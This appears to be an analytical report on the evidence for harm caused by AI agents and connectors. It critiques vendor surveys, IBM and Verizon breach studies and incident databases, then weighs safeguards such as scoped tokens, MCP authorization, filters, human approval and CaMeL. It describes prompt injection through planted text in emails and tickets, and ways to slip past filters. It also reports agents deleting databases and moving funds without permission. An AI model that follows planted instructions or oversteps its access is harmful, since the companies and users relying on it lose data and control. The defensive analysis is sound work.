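NeuralTrust's survey shows how much including organizations without agents can lower the reported incident rate. Of its 164 respondents, 46% worked at organizations that had not started adopting agents, and another 40% at organizations still running pilots. If all the incidents happened at the 54% that had at least started, the rate among those was 19.5 / 54, or about 36%, nearly twice the published 19.5%. EMA, by contrast, surveyed only organizations that were deploying or evaluating agents, according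 to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

### Sponsors who sell the remedy

A sponsor can get a high number without falsifying anything by choosing a broad question, offering many kinds of incident to tick and putting the largest result in the headline. Zenity and Token Security each helped the Alliance write the questionnaire, although the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. AvePoint follows its incident figures with a recommendation to buy an "AI agent management platform", which it sells.

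Survey sponsors can also withhold results. A company that sells protection for agents has little reason to publish a survey suggesting that most customers don't need it, so surveys that found few incidents may be missing from the public record. Nobody outside these companies knows how many unpublished surveys exist.

But a commercial interest doesn't guarantee a high figure. NeuralTrust also sells protection, and it published the lowest result in the table. It asked a yes-or-no question without listing possible incidents or mentioning suspicions or near misses. Its commercial interest shows mainly in how it presented the result. It attributed the lack of incidents to limited deployment and called it "the calm before acceleration". That may be right, but the same survey would have supported a headline saying that four in five companies had no incident.

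VentureBeat sells no security software, and its 18% figure for confirmed incidents is close to NeuralTrust's 19.5%. Both samples are small, so the agreement could be a coincidence, but the results suggest that surveys with a narrow question get figures far below 88%, whether or not the company running them sells security software.

### Who answers

Research firms often recruit respondents from online panels, whose members have agreed to take surveys, usually for a small reward. A firm can reach 500 security chiefs quickly this way, but it can't easily check that they all have that job. Some panel members also click through without reading the questions. If the true rate of incidents were 20% and a tenth of respondents said yes to every question, the survey would report 0.9 × 20% + 10% = 28%. A true rate of 90% would rise only to 91%, so this kind of carelessness distorts results most when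 incidents are rare.

Vorlon's survey may include such answers. TechSpective's *Most Companies Got Breached Through SaaS and AI Last Year* (2026) reports that, for each of 11 possible limitations, between 83% and 87% of respondents said their security tools had it to some degree. TechSpective and Huang both take this as evidence that existing tools share the same basic weakness. It could also mean that many respondents gave similar answers to every item. The published percentages fit both explanations, so telling them apart would require each respondent's answers.

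People who have dealt with an agent incident are also more likely to answer a survey about agent security than people whose agents work well. VentureBeat describes its sample as self-selected and calls the result a "directional signal". Most of the other publishers are less cautious, though their samples may also be self-selected.

Some samples also leave out most of the economy. AvePoint's respondents all work in healthcare, financial services or government, with roughly a third in each, according to the methods section of its full report. Its 88.4% figure is therefore not direct evidence about shops, factories or software companies. Healthcare, financial services and government handle unusually sensitive data under strict rules, so they could have more incidents or just more people whose job is to look for them.

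Survey answers also depend on the respondent's position in the company. Shadow AI Watch reports that 82% of executives in Gravitee's research felt confident in their policies against misuse by agents, while technical teams were more sceptical. A chief technology officer may not hear about a small incident that an engineer fixed quickly, or may hear about a suspected incident but not that it was a false alarm.

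### Incidents that respondents cannot see

Most of these biases probably raise the figures, but poor visibility can lower them, because respondents can report only incidents their company knows about. In the Zenity survey, 16% of respondents were highly confident they could detect threats specific to AI agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. Seven organizations in EMA's survey said they usually learned of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or another outsider. Others may have had similar incidents that no outsider reported.

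Even companies that notice incidents tend to notice them late. Cybersecurity Insiders' *2026 AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026) found that 91% of organizations discover what an agent did only after it has acted. The delay matters most for thefts, which are harder to notice than deletions.

Poor visibility can also raise the figures if the question includes suspected incidents. A company that can't reconstruct what an agent did can't rule it out as the cause of an unexplained change to a customer record, so the change may permanently remain a suspected agent incident. That company counts towards the 88% in Gravitee's survey, but it would probably have answered "no" to NeuralTrust's question.

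Respondents may also interpret "agent" differently. One may include every chatbot that can search the company's files, while another counts only software that acts without approval. The first will count more agents and have more incidents to attribute to them. Defining the term in the questionnaire would help, but respondents would still have to know what their colleagues' tools can do.

### One company, one count

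Every survey in the table counts organizations, so an organization appears once however many incidents it had and however serious they were. A company whose agent posted one message in the wrong channel adds as much to the total as one that lost its production database, as PocketOS did. EMA's "measurable impact" comes closest to measuring severity in the main surveys, but EMA doesn't break it down.

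A company with many agents is also more likely to have at least one incident, even if its agents are as safe as other companies'. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of causing an incident in a year, a company with 10 agents has about an 18% chance of at least one incident that year, and a company with 100 agents has about an 87% chance.

| Agents at the company | Chance of at least one incident in a year |
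|---|---|
| 10 | 18% |
| 37 | 53% |
| 74 | 78% |

Gravitee's respondents had an average of about 37 agents. If every agent carried the same, independent risk, doubling that number would raise a company's chance of an incident from 53% to 78%. In practice the risks aren't independent, because agents at one company often share a model and permissions and are managed with the same careless habits. But having more agents could partly explain why 63% of organizations with more than 1,000 employees had an incident or near miss in VentureBeat's survey, compared with 49% of smaller ones.

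### Confidence exceeds inventory

The surveys agree much more closely that companies know little about their own agents. EMA found that 47% of organizations had no automated, central inventory of their agents, and that 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a given agent had done in the past 30 days. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of more than 300 security executives, found that fewer than half could confidently say where their agents were, what they could access or what they were authorized to do.

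In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were nevertheless very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received just the access their task required. At least 61% were therefore confident without saying that their new agents were limited in this way. Some of them may have been only somewhat confident, and some companies may reduce the access later, but the overlap is too large to be explained by a few careless respondents.

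The Token Security survey gives a similar result. 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into the company's agents, but 82% had discovered agents in the past year that they had not known about. The two shares add up to 150%, so at least half of respondents were in both groups.

Finding an unknown agent can be a sign that the search works, so this is less contradictory than it looks. The Alliance's headline is that 82% of enterprises "have" unknown agents, but the respondents had already found theirs. But 41% had made such discoveries several times, and a company that keeps finding new agents probably has more that it hasn't found.

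The contradictions in Vorlon's survey are weaker. About 79% of respondents claimed to have a comprehensive, real-time map of how data moves between SaaS and AI products, while 87% apparently could not see what data those products exchanged. TechSpective concludes that both can't be true. But the 87% comes from the list of 11 limitations and includes anyone who reported "some level of limitation", so a security chief with a good but incomplete map could honestly give both answers.

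TechSpective also contrasts the nearly 90% of respondents who claimed strong or comprehensive control of OAuth tokens with the 27.4% who suffered a breach through tokens or API keys. Here too, both can be true. Salesloft's customers lost data in 2025 because a thief stole the tokens from Salesloft, and some of those customers may have had good controls of their own.

In AvePoint's survey, unauthorized access involving AI affected 72% of the organizations that were "very confident" of preventing it and 62% of those that were "extremely confident". Confident companies therefore still have many incidents. AvePoint also suggests that confidence may itself be a sign of risk, but the more confident group had the lower rate. To support the suggestion, AvePoint would need to show that companies with little confidence had a lower rate still.

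### Why the surveys give no rate, trend or cause

The surveys are decent evidence that many practitioners have seen agents cause problems. Hundreds of people across different samples reported them, and nearly a fifth of respondents answered yes to even the narrowest questions. The surveys didn't collect the information needed to calculate a rate of harm from these answers.

In Gravitee's survey, 88% of 750 companies, or 660, reported a confirmed or suspected incident. The companies averaged 36.9 agents each, or about 27,700 in total. If each of the 660 had exactly one incident, the rate would be one for every 42 agents. It could be much higher, because some companies may have had dozens of incidents, or lower if some of the suspected incidents never happened. Calculating a useful rate would require the number of confirmed incidents, the number of agents in use over the year, and ideally the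 number of actions those agents took.

The results don't show a trend either. In the order of the table, leaving out Vorlon's 99.4%, they are 19.5%, 47%, 88%, 65%, 30.4%, 54%, 88.4% and 65%. These figures vary too erratically to reflect real changes in companies. AvePoint first measured agent incidents separately in 2026, so it has no earlier figure for comparison. Its figure for generative AI as a whole rose from 75.1% to 89.5%, but that category includes chatbots.

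Gravitee ran another survey, of 750 executives, in June 2026. In *Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns*, Mitchell (2026) reports from this survey that large US and UK firms now have about 7.2 million agents and that the number appears to be doubling every six months, but gives no new incident rate. Such totals depend on a large extrapolation. Gravitee reached its earlier figure of 3 million by multiplying the average of 36.9 agents per surveyed firm by the official estimate of about 85,000 firms of that size. If the surveyed firms used more agents than other firms of that size, the total is too high.

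VentureBeat's survey comes closest to identifying a cause. Among 74 organizations where agents shared login credentials, 63.5% had an incident or near miss, compared with 40.9% of the 22 organizations where every agent had its own narrowly limited identity. VentureBeat suggests that this 23-point difference is significant, but notes that it is only an association. Because the second group is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to +46 points, so the true difference could be zero. The difference could also come from something else, such as company size. Separate identities are still worth introducing now for other reasons, including clearer logs.

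NeuralTrust's figures on causes come from even fewer companies. It reports that 68% of incidents involved prompt injection, but only about 32 respondents had an incident, so the figure represents about 22 companies. Respondents could choose several incident types, and NeuralTrust doesn't explain how they established what had happened. IBM's and Verizon's studies start from actual breaches, which helps with that problem but creates others.

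The share of incidents due to connectors is the hardest figure to extract. In Vorlon's survey, 30.8% of companies reported unauthorized removal of data through links between SaaS and AI products, and 27.4% reported a breach through tokens or keys. One stolen token could put a company in both groups, so the two percentages can't be added. The second group also includes companies whose stolen keys had nothing to do with AI. To find the connectors' share, researchers would have to ask about each incident separately, including which system the agent reached and whose token it used. Nearly half of EMA's respondents would struggle to answer, because they can't easily reconstruct what an agent did last month.

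## What do breach investigations and incident databases add?

IBM's and Verizon's annual studies cover organizations that have already had a breach, so they can examine how intruders got in and what the damage cost. Incident databases collect publicly disclosed events. Both give more detail than a yes-or-no survey question, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often agents cause harm because they leave out companies where nothing went wrong.

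### IBM's 602 breached organizations

For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026), the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organizations around the world that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, compared with 13% of 600 organizations in the previous year's report (IBM, 2025).

The 20% is a share of breached companies, not of all companies. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 companies had a breach last year, and 20 of those 100 had one that targeted AI. That is 20% of breached companies but only 2% of all companies. If 300 of the 1,000 had a breach, the same 20% would mean 6% of all companies. IBM's study can't show which figure is closer to the truth.

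The figure also doesn't isolate agents. "AI models or applications" can include a chatbot with no tools, and the attacks IBM lists include model inversion, in which an outsider reconstructs training data from a model's answers. The category closest to connectors is "compromised APIs, applications, or plug-ins", which IBM names as a cause of 27% of the AI breaches. That would be about 30 to 35 organizations. Misconfigured cloud systems account for another 27%. *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026) gives about one in five for these entry points, but IBM's own number is safer to quote.

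The rise from 13% to more than 20% is probably not due to chance, which would produce such a gap between two random samples of this size about one time in a thousand. But in 2025, another 8% of organizations did not know whether they had had such a breach, so the true share that year could have been between 13% and 21%. Some of the rise may therefore come from companies getting better at noticing these breaches, and some from companies using more AI.

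IBM's cost figures need similar care. Joos reports an average of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI and $4.70 million for the others, while the average for all breaches was $4.99 million. If the two groups together cover all breaches, the AI group must make up (4.99 − 4.70) / (5.33 − 4.70), or 46%, of them. "Involving AI" therefore probably covers much more than the 20% whose AI systems were the target. The AI group may also contain larger companies, whose breaches would cost more anyway.

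IBM reports that one in four malicious breaches was "AI-enabled", meaning that the attackers used AI, mostly for deepfakes and malware. The victims could include companies that use no AI themselves.

### The missing comparison behind the 92%

Joos also reports that 92% of the organizations with an AI-related incident had inadequate access controls for their AI systems. The 2025 figure was 97%. Showing that poor controls caused the incidents would require comparing these figures with the share among organizations that had no AI incident.

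For example, suppose 120 of the 602 organizations had an AI incident, and 110 of those (92%) had poor controls. The table shows how the result depends on how many of the 482 without an incident also had poor controls. The percentages in the first column are invented.

| Poor controls among the 482 others | AI incidents among all organizations with poor controls | AI incidents among all organizations with good controls |
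|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 4% |
| 92% | 20% | 20% |
| 98% | 19% | 50% |

The 92% figure is consistent with all three rows. Organizations with poor controls have nearly eight times the incident rate of those with good controls in the first row, the same rate in the second, and a lower rate in the third.

Even the first row would show only an association. Organizations with good controls may also have more security staff or fewer AI applications, and people may judge their controls more harshly after an incident. Cases such as PocketOS, where the agent used a token meant for another job to delete data, are a better argument for restricting an agent's access.

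### Verizon's broad "third party"

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. The data come from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement agencies and insurers. The breaches took place between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, so they could include the Salesloft Drift thefts but not the later ones at Vercel, Klue and Airbyte.

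Verizon counts an event as a breach only if someone confirmed that data reached an unauthorized party. If an agent deletes a database without exposing the data, Verizon calls that an "incident" and does not include it in its count of 22,000 breaches.

Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches, up from 30% a year earlier. Verizon uses "third party" for three situations:

- an attacker uses a flaw in a vendor's software, or tampers with the software itself;
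- the vendor stores the company's data, and the attacker takes it from there;
- the vendor has a connection to the company's systems, and the attacker gets in through it.

A stolen connector token fits the last of these, and Verizon classifies the Drift thefts under the last two. But a breach can also count as third-party involvement if a company failed to patch a flaw in its own firewall, even if no supplier held its data or keys. Exploited flaws appeared in 32% of breaches, up from 18%, so they may explain much of the increase in third-party involvement.

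Changes in Verizon's data collection may explain some of the rest. Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. One break-in at a supplier with hundreds of customers can add hundreds of breaches to the total. The 48% is good evidence that suppliers and their software matter, but it doesn't show how many breaches came through connectors, let alone AI connectors.

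Verizon says little about companies' own agents. Its main analysis discusses agents as tools for attackers and as a source of web traffic. Verizon also advises companies to watch service and machine accounts, because attackers will probably use those in an "agentic AI future". It sorts those who cause breaches into outsiders, insiders and business partners, so an investigator who found that an agent had leaked a file would presumably have to record the leak as an employee's error.

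Most of Verizon's other AI findings concern employees' own use of AI. The share of employees who regularly use AI on company devices rose from 15% to 45% in a year, and 67% of users did so through non-company accounts. Source code was the most common type of data that employees sent to unapproved AI services.

Verizon's data on cloud permissions are more relevant to connectors. Suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in their cloud systems. If connector permissions are fixed as slowly, a token with too much access could keep it for most of a year.

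Verizon does not claim that its sample represents all breaches, and it warns that ransomware may be overrepresented. Its margin of error of 0.9 percentage points covers only random variation. In an appendix to Verizon's report, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue explains that finding ransomware in 48% of breaches does not mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit. The same warning applies to the third-party figure, which is also 48%.

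### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database accepts public reports, mostly news articles, and its editors group those about the same event into one entry. The OECD's monitor relies more on automation. Software gathers news articles, and a language model determines whether each describes an "incident", in which AI led to harm, or a "hazard", which could plausibly lead to harm.

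The entry *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* in the OECD's incident monitor shows how incident databases can mislead. It summarises an article about a report on API security, in which 32% of organizations had experienced API-related breaches. According to the entry's AI-generated explanation, the article describes no specific case of harm from AI and is classified as a hazard. Yet someone who read only the title would take it as evidence of many incidents involving agents. The entry also turns a finding about many organizations into one item in a list of events. The OECD warns readers not to present the monitor's information as its official view.

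Both databases depend on somebody making an event public. They miss thefts that nobody noticed, leaks that a company dealt with quietly, and cases in which nobody realised an agent was involved. They probably also contain too many dramatic failures of well-known products, because journalists prefer to write about those. The databases help identify what kinds of failure occur, but the number of entries partly reflects how much news coverage failures receive.

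### How Cyera got from 7,246 records to 344 cases

Halamish and Tokarev's study for Cyera separated accidents from attacks. They collected 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on both databases, the security press, AI safety research and online discussions of failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, identify damage by agents and sort it into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to companies, about 5% of the records, of which 188 involved no outside attacker.

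Using a model is a reasonable way to get through thousands of records, but the study doesn't report how many of the model's decisions the reviewers changed. It is also unclear whether they checked the 6,902 records left out of the final set. If the model wrongly rejected 2% of those, the study missed about 138 cases.

The published categories also don't match either total.

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
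| Poor access controls, bypassed safeguards and agents gaining extra privileges | 59 |
| Exposed data and secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| Sum | 218 |

The categories add up to 218 cases, which is 30 more than the 188 without an attacker and 126 fewer than the full 344. Some cases may belong to two categories, or the researchers may have classified only some of the 344. They don't explain the difference, so it isn't clear which total to use to calculate each category's percentage.

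The 137 cases of real-world damage fall into four subgroups. The largest is deletion and destroyed code, with 65 cases. Another 30 involved disrupted services, 23 involved false or corrupted records that nobody noticed at first, and 19 involved financial losses.

Some of the examples don't closely fit a study of companies. In one, a user reported on GitHub that Claude Code had moved about 1,446 USDT, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, between the user's own trading accounts without permission. Other cases involve robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. The study also includes a leak of Sears customer records, which it attributes to a publicly accessible database or API behind an AI support service, though such a leak could have happened without an agent doing anything wrong.

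In three cases, an agent stuck in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000. The researchers call them separate incidents and describe three different systems. The matching amounts may be a coincidence, or the cases may be one story retold in several places.

### The jump after December 2025

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp increase from December. They attribute the increase to companies adopting coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. That explanation is plausible, but it would mean that cases rose because more agents were in use, not because each agent had become more dangerous.

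The number of cases in such a dataset equals the number of agents in use multiplied by the harmful events per agent, the share of those events that become public, and the share of public events that the researchers find. If the number of agents tripled, the share of events that become public doubled, and the share of public events that the researchers find rose by 50%, the dataset would have nine times as many cases (3 × 2 × 1.5), even with no change in the risk per agent.

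The last two factors could easily have changed. A few widely read stories about deleted databases give people with similar experiences more reason to post about them, and journalists more reason to look for them. Coding agents also have public bug trackers, where users describe failures that a company might otherwise keep to itself. Researchers in May 2026 could probably find a post from March more easily than one from early 2025.

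Total harm has probably still risen. If many more agents are in use and each is as risky as before, more companies will lose data, but the dataset can't show how many more. Halamish and Tokarev think public reports miss most leaks of secrets and most cases of excessive access, since a company can fix these without telling anyone. They are probably right, although Cyera sells data security products and benefits if companies believe the problem is larger than it looks.

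### An official survey with a random sample

Unlike the vendors' studies, the UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) uses a random sample. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the research company Ipsos questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. DSIT weighted the answers to match the country's businesses, excluding sole traders and businesses with no IT. The margin of error for all businesses is at most 2.6 percentage points.

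In the survey, 43% of businesses had noticed a breach or attack in the past year. This measure is much broader than Verizon's because it can include failed attacks. Among the affected businesses, 51% had experienced only phishing, so about 21% of all businesses had experienced another kind of breach or attack. Only 3% had been the victim of a cyber crime other than phishing.

The survey's main findings cover whether businesses use AI and how they manage the risks, but they include no figure for incidents involving agents or connectors. DSIT found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices for it, which is about 7% of all businesses. Only 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses.

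A survey question about agents could produce a useful estimate even if incidents were rare. If 1% of businesses reported an incident, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point, small enough to rule out a rate near the vendors' 88%. The estimate for large businesses would be much less precise because the sample had only 155 of them.

Even with a random sample, the survey may underestimate the true number of incidents. DSIT warns that businesses can report only what they have detected, and that those with serious incidents may be less willing to take part. The UK Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* also found that the government should communicate the uncertainty more clearly. The 2026/2027 survey is already under way, according to DCMS's *Cyber security breaches survey*.

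### What each method can estimate

| Method | Frequency | Severity | Cause | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor surveys | Only among respondents, with varying definitions | Rarely | Associations at most | Only if they repeat the same questions |
| IBM | Only among breached organizations | Average cost | Entry points, but no comparison group | Yearly, though AI use and detection also change |
| Verizon | No | Ransoms paid and types of data taken | How intruders got in | Yearly, though contributors change |
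| Incident databases and Cyera | No | Individual examples | Sometimes, for a single case | Only in public reports |
| UK government survey | Yes, for attacks that businesses notice, but not for agents | Costs as businesses perceive them | No | Yes, with a stable method |

Estimates of severity differ enormously. The average breach in IBM's data cost $4.99 million, while the median UK business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, and even the 95th percentile was only £4,000. Both estimates can be right, because most UK businesses are very small, many of the attacks had no effect, and a few huge losses can raise an average without affecting the median.

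For the same reason, multiplying figures from different sources doesn't produce a reliable rate. If 43% of businesses had a breach or attack, and 20% of breached organizations had a breach that targeted AI, the rate for all businesses would seem to be 8.6%. Starting instead with the 3% of businesses that had a non-phishing crime would give 0.6%. The 14-fold difference comes from the definition of a breach, and neither the 43% nor the 3% describes the group that IBM studied.

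None of these methods provides strong evidence about causes. The best evidence on causes still comes from investigations of single breaches, such as Mandiant's at Salesloft, in which investigators can trace an intruder from one system to the next. But a single investigation can't show how typical the breach is.

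## Which safeguards exist, and how much do they achieve?

Access controls limit what an agent can reach. They work regardless of why the agent acts, so they help against accidents and stolen tokens as well as planted text. Other defences limit what planted text can make an agent do with the access it has. Researchers have tried these defences against thousands of test attacks, while the evidence on access controls comes mostly from surveys and from working out what would have prevented past incidents.

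### Access controls

Most of these controls are older than AI agents, and each addresses a failure that companies have already had.

| Safeguard | How it works | A failure it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The company lists every agent, its owner and its connections | Agents that nobody knew about | Agents that employees add without telling anyone |
| Separate identity | Each agent has its own account and keys | Logs that show an employee's name for an agent's work | The account may still have too much access |
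| Narrow scopes | A token allows only the actions the task needs | The "Allow All" grant at Vercel | Vendors that offer only broad scopes |
| Read-only default | The agent cannot change anything until someone allows it | Kiro's deletion of an AWS environment | Leaks through search terms, and bad advice |
| Short-lived tokens | A key expires within minutes or hours | Reuse of stolen keys | Thieves who also take the refresh token |
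| Revocation when a project ends | The owner cancels the agent's grants and keys | The Klue credential left over from an abandoned trial | Data that a thief has already copied |
| Approved connector list | Employees can connect only to servers the company has checked | The fake Postmark server | Faults in approved servers, such as Asana's |
| Logs that name the agent | Each record shows which agent acted and for whom | Investigations that cannot tell an employee from an agent | The harm itself, which logs only help to explain |

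A company cannot limit or switch off an agent it doesn't know about, so its other controls depend on an inventory of its agents. In Okta's survey of 306 security executives, 47% were confident that they could identify all their agents, 46% that they could centrally control what the agents access, and 45% that they could authorize what individual agents do. In each case, fewer than 30% strongly agreed that they could.

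Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* found that 90% of executives were confident in their organization's visibility into AI tools, while 52% of employees admitted to using such tools without approval. An inventory based on what managers believe will therefore have gaps. Starting from the systems that hold the data is safer, because they can usually list the grants and keys they have issued. Even then, a key's label may not show that an agent can use it. PocketOS, for example, had created its token for managing web domains.

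Once a company has found an agent, it can give the agent an identity. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA, the NSA and their counterparts in Canada, New Zealand and the UK, recommends that each agent have its own cryptographic keys. It also recommends keeping a registry of trusted agents and refusing access to any agent not listed there. In Okta's survey, 21% of organizations relied on shared credentials or on service accounts with broad permissions. Only about a quarter managed agents through a dedicated access framework, according to Channel Dive.

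Giving an agent a separate identity can create a new problem if its account has more access than the employee using it. The connected system should check the permissions of both. Suppose an agent may read tickets and contracts, and an employee may read tickets and payroll records. When the agent works for that employee, it should be able to read only the tickets. The employee then cannot use the agent to read contracts, and anyone who misleads the agent cannot use it to reach payroll records.

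Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them, but the thief who broke into Klue also took refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens. In such cases somebody has to revoke the grant. Okta found that 26% of organizations could revoke a rogue agent's access within minutes and 55% within hours, while 5% could not identify or stop such an agent. Quick revocation would have helped Salesloft's customers, whose stolen tokens worked for days, but not PocketOS, which lost its database to a single request.

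Revoking access at the end of a project also requires an owner who knows that the project has ended. In survey results that Business Wire distributed in March 2026, 28% of respondents said the security team took the lead on managing agents' identity and access, 21% named developers or engineers, and 19% named IT. If nobody is clearly responsible, an unused key can stay valid for years.

Okta argues from a survey that organizations with more mature controls contain rogue agents faster. Half of those that rated themselves "advanced" could revoke access within minutes, and none was unable to stop a rogue agent. But Okta defined "advanced" as having automated, real-time access controls, so fast revocation is almost part of the definition. Okta also sells such controls. The survey doesn't show that advanced organizations had fewer incidents, which would be much better evidence.

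### What MCP requires since July 2026

*Authorization* (2026), the part of the Model Context Protocol specification on access to remote servers, still makes authorization optional, so the rules below don't protect companies that run a server without a login.

For servers that use authorization, the most useful rule ties each token to one server. The client must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must not accept or forward tokens meant for another server. If an attacker steals the token for a ticketing server, the chat server should refuse it, but the ticketing server will still accept it. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) doesn't list this rule among the changes since November 2025, so it was already in place by then.

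The July revision mainly tightened how clients deal with several authorization servers. An assistant with ten connectors may log in at ten such servers, and a malicious server could try to obtain another server's login code. The revision recommends that authorization servers include their identity in the reply, and the maintainers expect to make this mandatory. If a reply includes an identity, the client must compare it with the one it recorded at the start before sending the code anywhere. Clients must also keep the credentials from each authorization server separate.

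The specification encourages narrow scopes but doesn't enforce them. A server should state which scopes a request needs, and the client should request only those. If the agent later needs more, the client sends another request, which the specification calls step-up authorization. For example, an assistant could start with permission to read tickets and request permission to edit them only when an employee first asks for an edit.

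When the client asks again, however, it should include all the scopes it already had so that it doesn't lose them. The Agentic AI Foundation says this helps with long tasks that need extra privileges along the way, but it also means that access tends to grow. An assistant that needed to edit one ticket in March may still be able to edit every ticket in June unless somebody cancels the grant.

The revision also documents a standard way to attach a trace identifier to each request. If the client and all the servers record it, investigators can follow one task across several logs, though they would still need the text the model had read.

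### Administrators' settings and Cross App Access

Administrators can restrict connectors in Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor, but they have to do so separately in each product. A company that uses all three has to keep the settings consistent itself.

Cross App Access, a protocol from Okta, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service through which employees log in to their work software. MCP includes it as an optional extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization. According to the Model Context Protocol project's announcement, it works as follows:

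1. An administrator approves an MCP server for certain groups or roles.
2. An employee logs in to the assistant through the identity provider.
3. The assistant obtains a signed statement from the identity provider about who the employee is.
4. The assistant exchanges this statement for an access token from the MCP server's authorization server.

Employees never see a consent screen for individual servers. The security team can see and revoke connections in one place, and employees can no longer link a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

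The announcement describes the extension as stable, but few products supported it at launch. The announcement names Okta as the first identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and servers from seven companies, including Asana, Atlassian and Linear. It doesn't mention ChatGPT, Cursor, Gemini or Codex. In June, Okta (2026) described the Claude connection as a beta programme. Okta has since said that the official MCP development kits support the extension in TypeScript and Java, with Python in progress.

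Cross App Access would probably not have prevented the Vercel breach on its own. A Vercel employee approved an ordinary OAuth grant for a product the company hadn't chosen, so Vercel would also have had to block such grants. Under Cross App Access, the agent also acts with the employee's groups and roles, so a ticket with planted instructions can still mislead it.

The extension may even widen the attack surface. Its designers complain that asking every employee to authorize every server keeps most data and tools "switched off". With central approval, an employee's assistant connects to all approved servers at the first login, whether or not the employee needs them. Administrators can avoid this by approving servers for small groups, though approving them for everyone is more convenient.

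### Training and filters

Training a model to ignore planted instructions helps protect every company that uses it, across all connectors, without any work by the company. It makes successful attacks rarer but does not rule them out.

A filter is a separate program, often another AI model, that scans text for instructions before the agent reads it or for secrets before the agent sends it. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security. An attacker can keep trying until a message gets through.

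A filter can be worth having even though, as Willison rightly says, it can't guarantee safety. If a model follows 2% of planted instructions and a filter misses 5% of them, and their failures are independent, the two together would let through 0.1%. In practice the figure would be higher, because an attacker can look for wording that gets past both. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have generally proved weaker once attackers adapted.

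### Human approval

An approval step can stop any harmful action, whatever caused it, if the employee notices that something is wrong. This is hard for someone who approves requests all day. Suppose an agent asks for approval 40 times a day, and one request in 2,000 is harmful because of planted text. The employee would see a harmful request about once every 50 working days. Claude Code's users accept the great majority of its requests, which is reasonable if most of them are fine, but it makes careful reading less likely.

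Companies can reduce approval fatigue by asking users for approval less often. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose three tiers. An agent could read open data without asking. It would need a quick confirmation to change something in the user's environment if the request included untrusted data. Sending an email or moving money would require stronger approval. They expect the tiers to let agents complete more tasks, but report no test of them with agents.

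The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend requiring approval for actions where a mistake could do serious damage, such as deleting critical records. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval. If the agent decided, planted text could lead it to conclude that no approval was necessary.

The employee also needs the right information. A request to "send the summary" is hard to judge without seeing the recipient and the full text. Even with both, an employee who hasn't read the sources can't tell whether the summary is accurate.

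### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, fixes an agent's possible actions in advance, so it doesn't rely on a model recognising an attack. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, gives the example of a user who wants to send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting and whose latest email contains Bob's address.

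1. A "privileged" model reads only the user's request. It writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email but doesn't show it to the privileged model.
3. A "quarantined" model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted, because it came from an untrusted email.
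5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for outgoing mail. If the policy trusts that address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter can ask the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox would have no effect, because the program contains no such step and the quarantined model can't add one. The email could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. Willison's 2023 design, which also separated the two models, had this weakness. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to catch such an address.

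Someone also has to write a policy for each tool and keep it up to date. If the policies are too strict, the user gets many approval requests, which brings back approval fatigue.

### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

Having to plan everything in advance also makes the agent less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failed tasks needed a step that became apparent only after the agent had seen some data. In other cases, one agent couldn't find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby period instead, and the agent that had requested it carried on with its plan without noticing.

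Estimates of how much safeguards reduce agents' task completion vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* gives a 2025 completion rate for CaMeL on the AgentDojo tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the same tests to compare it with a new design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), by Garby, Gordon and Sands, used only AgentDojo's banking tasks.

| Source | Setting | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Comparison |
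|---|---|---|---|
| Tallam and Miller | AgentDojo, 2025 | 67% | None given |
| *SecureClaw* | AgentDojo, 97 tasks | 30% | 61% with SecureClaw |
| *The LLMbda Calculus* | AgentDojo banking, with policies on | 37.5% | About twice as many with policies off |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues | Industrial maintenance, several agents, no policies | 21.6 points fewer than without CaMeL | 13.4 points fewer for the two strongest models |

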